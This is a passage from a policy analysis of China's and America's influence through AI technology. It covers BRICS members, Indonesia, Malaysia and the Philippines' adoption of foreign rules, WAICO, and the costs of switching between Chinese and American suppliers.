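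Washington could set this condition because G42 wanted advanced American technology that nobody else could supply in quantity. Beijing's AI offer gives it less leverage because the most attractive part, free copies of open models, has many substitutes, and China can't withhold a model it has already given away. Beijing could threaten to stop future releases, and the export controls it drafted in October would give it better tools for that. But the threat would weaken as soon as another country's open models were nearly as good.

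China might have more leverage over countries that want engineers, data centres or loans, because it can delay these or give them to someone else. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of AI from that of everything else China provides. If South Africa backed a Chinese proposal on AI at the United Nations, the reason could be Beijing's help with AI, but it could also be trade, a shared distrust of Washington, or South African officials' support for the proposal itself.

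Jiang's description of BRICS also suggests that China has the least leverage over the members with the most money to spend. India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE depend heavily on American technology and are trying to limit the risks. Saudi and Emirati investors, for example, negotiate contract terms that protect them if Washington changes its rules. Russia and Iran have little access to Western technology because of sanctions, so they would probably work with China whatever it offered. Brazil, South Africa and Egypt are in between and are looking for alternatives to Western suppliers, so China's offer is most likely to change their choices. Jiang thinks these differences among members make it harder for BRICS to buy equipment together or share computing power.

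### Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines

Buying plenty of Chinese technology does not seem to have led Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines to copy Chinese rules. In *Neither convergence nor resistance*, Carrozza (2026) of the Peace Research Institute Oslo compared the three countries using interviews, speeches and policy documents. She found that China's influence on their rules remains limited, despite its large economic presence.

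Indonesia, the Philippines and Malaysia mainly follow cybersecurity standards that Western countries shaped. Indonesia's national cyber agency bases its guidance on ISO 27001, an international standard for protecting information. The Philippines modelled its privacy law on the EU's. Malaysia has endorsed UN norms and trains its specialists with Canadian companies and EU programmes, according to IANS's *Southeast Asian nations adopting China's digital tech* (2026), which summarises an article Carrozza wrote for The Diplomat. Officials who were happy to accept Chinese equipment repeatedly told interviewers that they did not trust Chinese platforms.

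Once banks, telecoms companies and auditors have organised their work around ISO standards, changing to a Chinese system would be very expensive, and every new regulation adds to the cost. Because China started late, these switching costs protect its competitors' standards, just as Thibaut expects switching costs to protect Chinese equipment.

Ethical rules for AI are newer, and the three governments have mixed foreign ideas with their own. Indonesian officials filter international principles through Pancasila, the country's founding philosophy. A Filipino data scientist said that a model that passed a bias test abroad might still need retraining on Philippine data. Most of the foreign ideas came from Western countries, the United Nations and the regional group ASEAN, and very few came from China.

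CNAS's *Countering the Digital Silk Road* (2025), a study of Indonesia by a Washington think tank, describes the Digital Silk Road as central to a Chinese strategy to challenge and eventually replace the American-led digital order. That may be Beijing's strategy, but Carrozza's evidence about what Indonesian regulators enforce suggests that it hasn't yet succeeded in shaping rules, even in a country where CNAS takes the threat seriously.

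These three countries are a limited basis for generalising. The comparison leaves out Cambodia and Laos because their heavy reliance on outside money and technology limits their freedom to make policy. Those two countries, both founding signatories of WAICO, would be the most likely to adopt Chinese rules along with Chinese equipment. Several of the policy documents also date from 2019 to 2023, before Chinese language models became popular. The findings show that governments with capable officials and several suppliers can buy Chinese technology without copying Chinese rules, but a government with neither might not be able to.

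The result could also change within the three countries. IANS's *China builds digital infrastructure in Southeast Asia* (2026) quotes the Oslo institute's later finding that "Chinese hardware is widespread but Chinese rules are not". According to the institute's report, this will last only while governments have other rules to draw on. If Western governments stopped sending experts and paying for training, as Basu says the United States has begun to do, a Chinese draft might be the only one available. Carrozza, in *Discourse and Norms along China's Digital Silk Road*, recommends that countries with Chinese projects use open tenders and independent audits, which would help no matter who wrote the rules.

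The Philippine privacy law poses a deeper problem for the four steps, because the EU influenced it without first supplying the country's networks or AI models. Foreign companies often follow EU law everywhere because they want to sell in Europe, and a legislature in a hurry can copy an existing law. Jiang calls this the "Brussels Effect". Europe has had more influence on Philippine data rules than China has, though China has sold the country far more equipment. To catch up, China may need to write laws and standards that other governments find useful, more than it needs to increase downloads.

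WAICO could eventually produce rules, but Southeast Asia is still writing its own. On 14 November 2026 ASEAN's members signed a digital economy agreement with common rules for matters such as digital identity, electronic invoices and contracts. Pitlo expects the agreement to help Chinese companies sell more in the region. It could do so without giving China any say over the rules.

### What counts as agreeing with China?

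Thibaut sees more alignment in diplomacy. In February 2026, she named Saudi Arabia, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Vietnam and Cuba among the countries close to China on AI. The WAICO signatures in July are a rough test of her list. Ethiopia, Vietnam and Cuba signed, but Saudi Arabia and Nigeria did not. This suggests that a country can support Chinese positions at the UN without wanting to join a Chinese-led organisation.

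It is also hard to know who is influencing whom. Thibaut notes that China wins support by deliberately reflecting what developing countries already want, such as training and respect for sovereignty. Their votes for a Chinese text may therefore reflect their influence on China as much as China's influence on them.

Governments can also adopt similar policies for their own reasons. Basu notes that India and Indonesia, both democracies, have blocked online content and shut down the internet, as have Iran and Russia. He attributes this mainly to domestic politics. Indian officials did not need training in China to learn how to cut off a region's mobile data, and their government remains among the most wary of Chinese technology.

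### Do American suppliers create less dependence?

The US government also wants other countries to rely on its technology. Under its AI action plan, the United States must "drive adoption of American AI systems, computing hardware, and standards throughout the world" and turn its lead into an enduring alliance. Lee (2026) quotes the plan in a brief that Google sponsored for the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank.

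The Atlantic Council estimates that the American companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google receive close to two-thirds of the world's spending on cloud services, while China's Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei together receive less than 10 percent. Customers in rich countries account for much of that spending, so the gap may be smaller in Africa, where Huawei built most of the 4G networks. But a country that refused every Chinese offer in order to avoid dependence would usually end up depending on an American company instead.

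How hard it is to leave depends on the product as well as the supplier's country.

| What a ministry uses | What it must do to leave | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese open-weight model on its own machine | Test another model and retrain any add-on | Nobody can take back the copy, but new versions may stop |
| Chinese model on the developer's online service | Find another host, if the weights are public | The developer or Beijing |
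| Closed American model | Change to a different model | The developer or Washington |
| American cloud service | Move its data and adapt its software | The cloud company or Washington |
| Huawei network and cloud | Replace equipment, move data, retrain staff | Huawei or Beijing |
| Nvidia chips it already owns | Buy other chips and adapt its software | Washington can block new purchases |

The Chinese reply is convincing for the model alone, because an open Chinese model leaves its user less dependent on the supplier than a closed American one does. Openness doesn't make the model safer, since censorship and weak security can remain in the weights. Chinese and American companies both make it expensive to leave their clouds and networks, and the contract terms probably matter more than the supplier's nationality.

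Washington has also been more willing to use its position in AI, and its rules are hard to predict. In January 2025 it issued a rule that limited or blocked access to advanced American chips for nearly all BRICS members, then withdrew it in May. Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War*, from a research institute in Singapore, reports that a year later American officials publicly accused a Bangkok company with ties to Thailand's national AI programme of helping to divert billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia-powered servers to Chinese companies. Thailand had been courting data-centre investment from both the United States and China.

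Dependence on China can still be harmful. A country can face pressure from both China and the United States at once. The Philippines' two main mobile networks, Smart and Globe, faced it when Washington stepped up its campaign against Chinese technology. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says America is winning hearts and minds in the Philippines while "China is winning pockets". Aqil (2026), in *ASEAN must navigate US-China AI rivalry*, reports a similar concern about Southeast Asia as a whole, which is caught between WAICO and the American-led initiative Pax Silica.

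Using both Chinese and American suppliers gives a government some protection. A South African hospital that runs a Chinese model on American chips can keep using both if Beijing stops publishing new models or Washington stops selling new chips, but it would have trouble when it needed to expand or update.

Some countries would prefer to rely on neither China nor the United States. In July 2024 Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, announced a public investment of about $4 billion in AI and asked why a country of 200 million people had to depend on China, the United States, South Korea or Japan. The money could pay for a supercomputer, Brazilian engineers and models that are better at Portuguese, but the chips would almost certainly still come from abroad.
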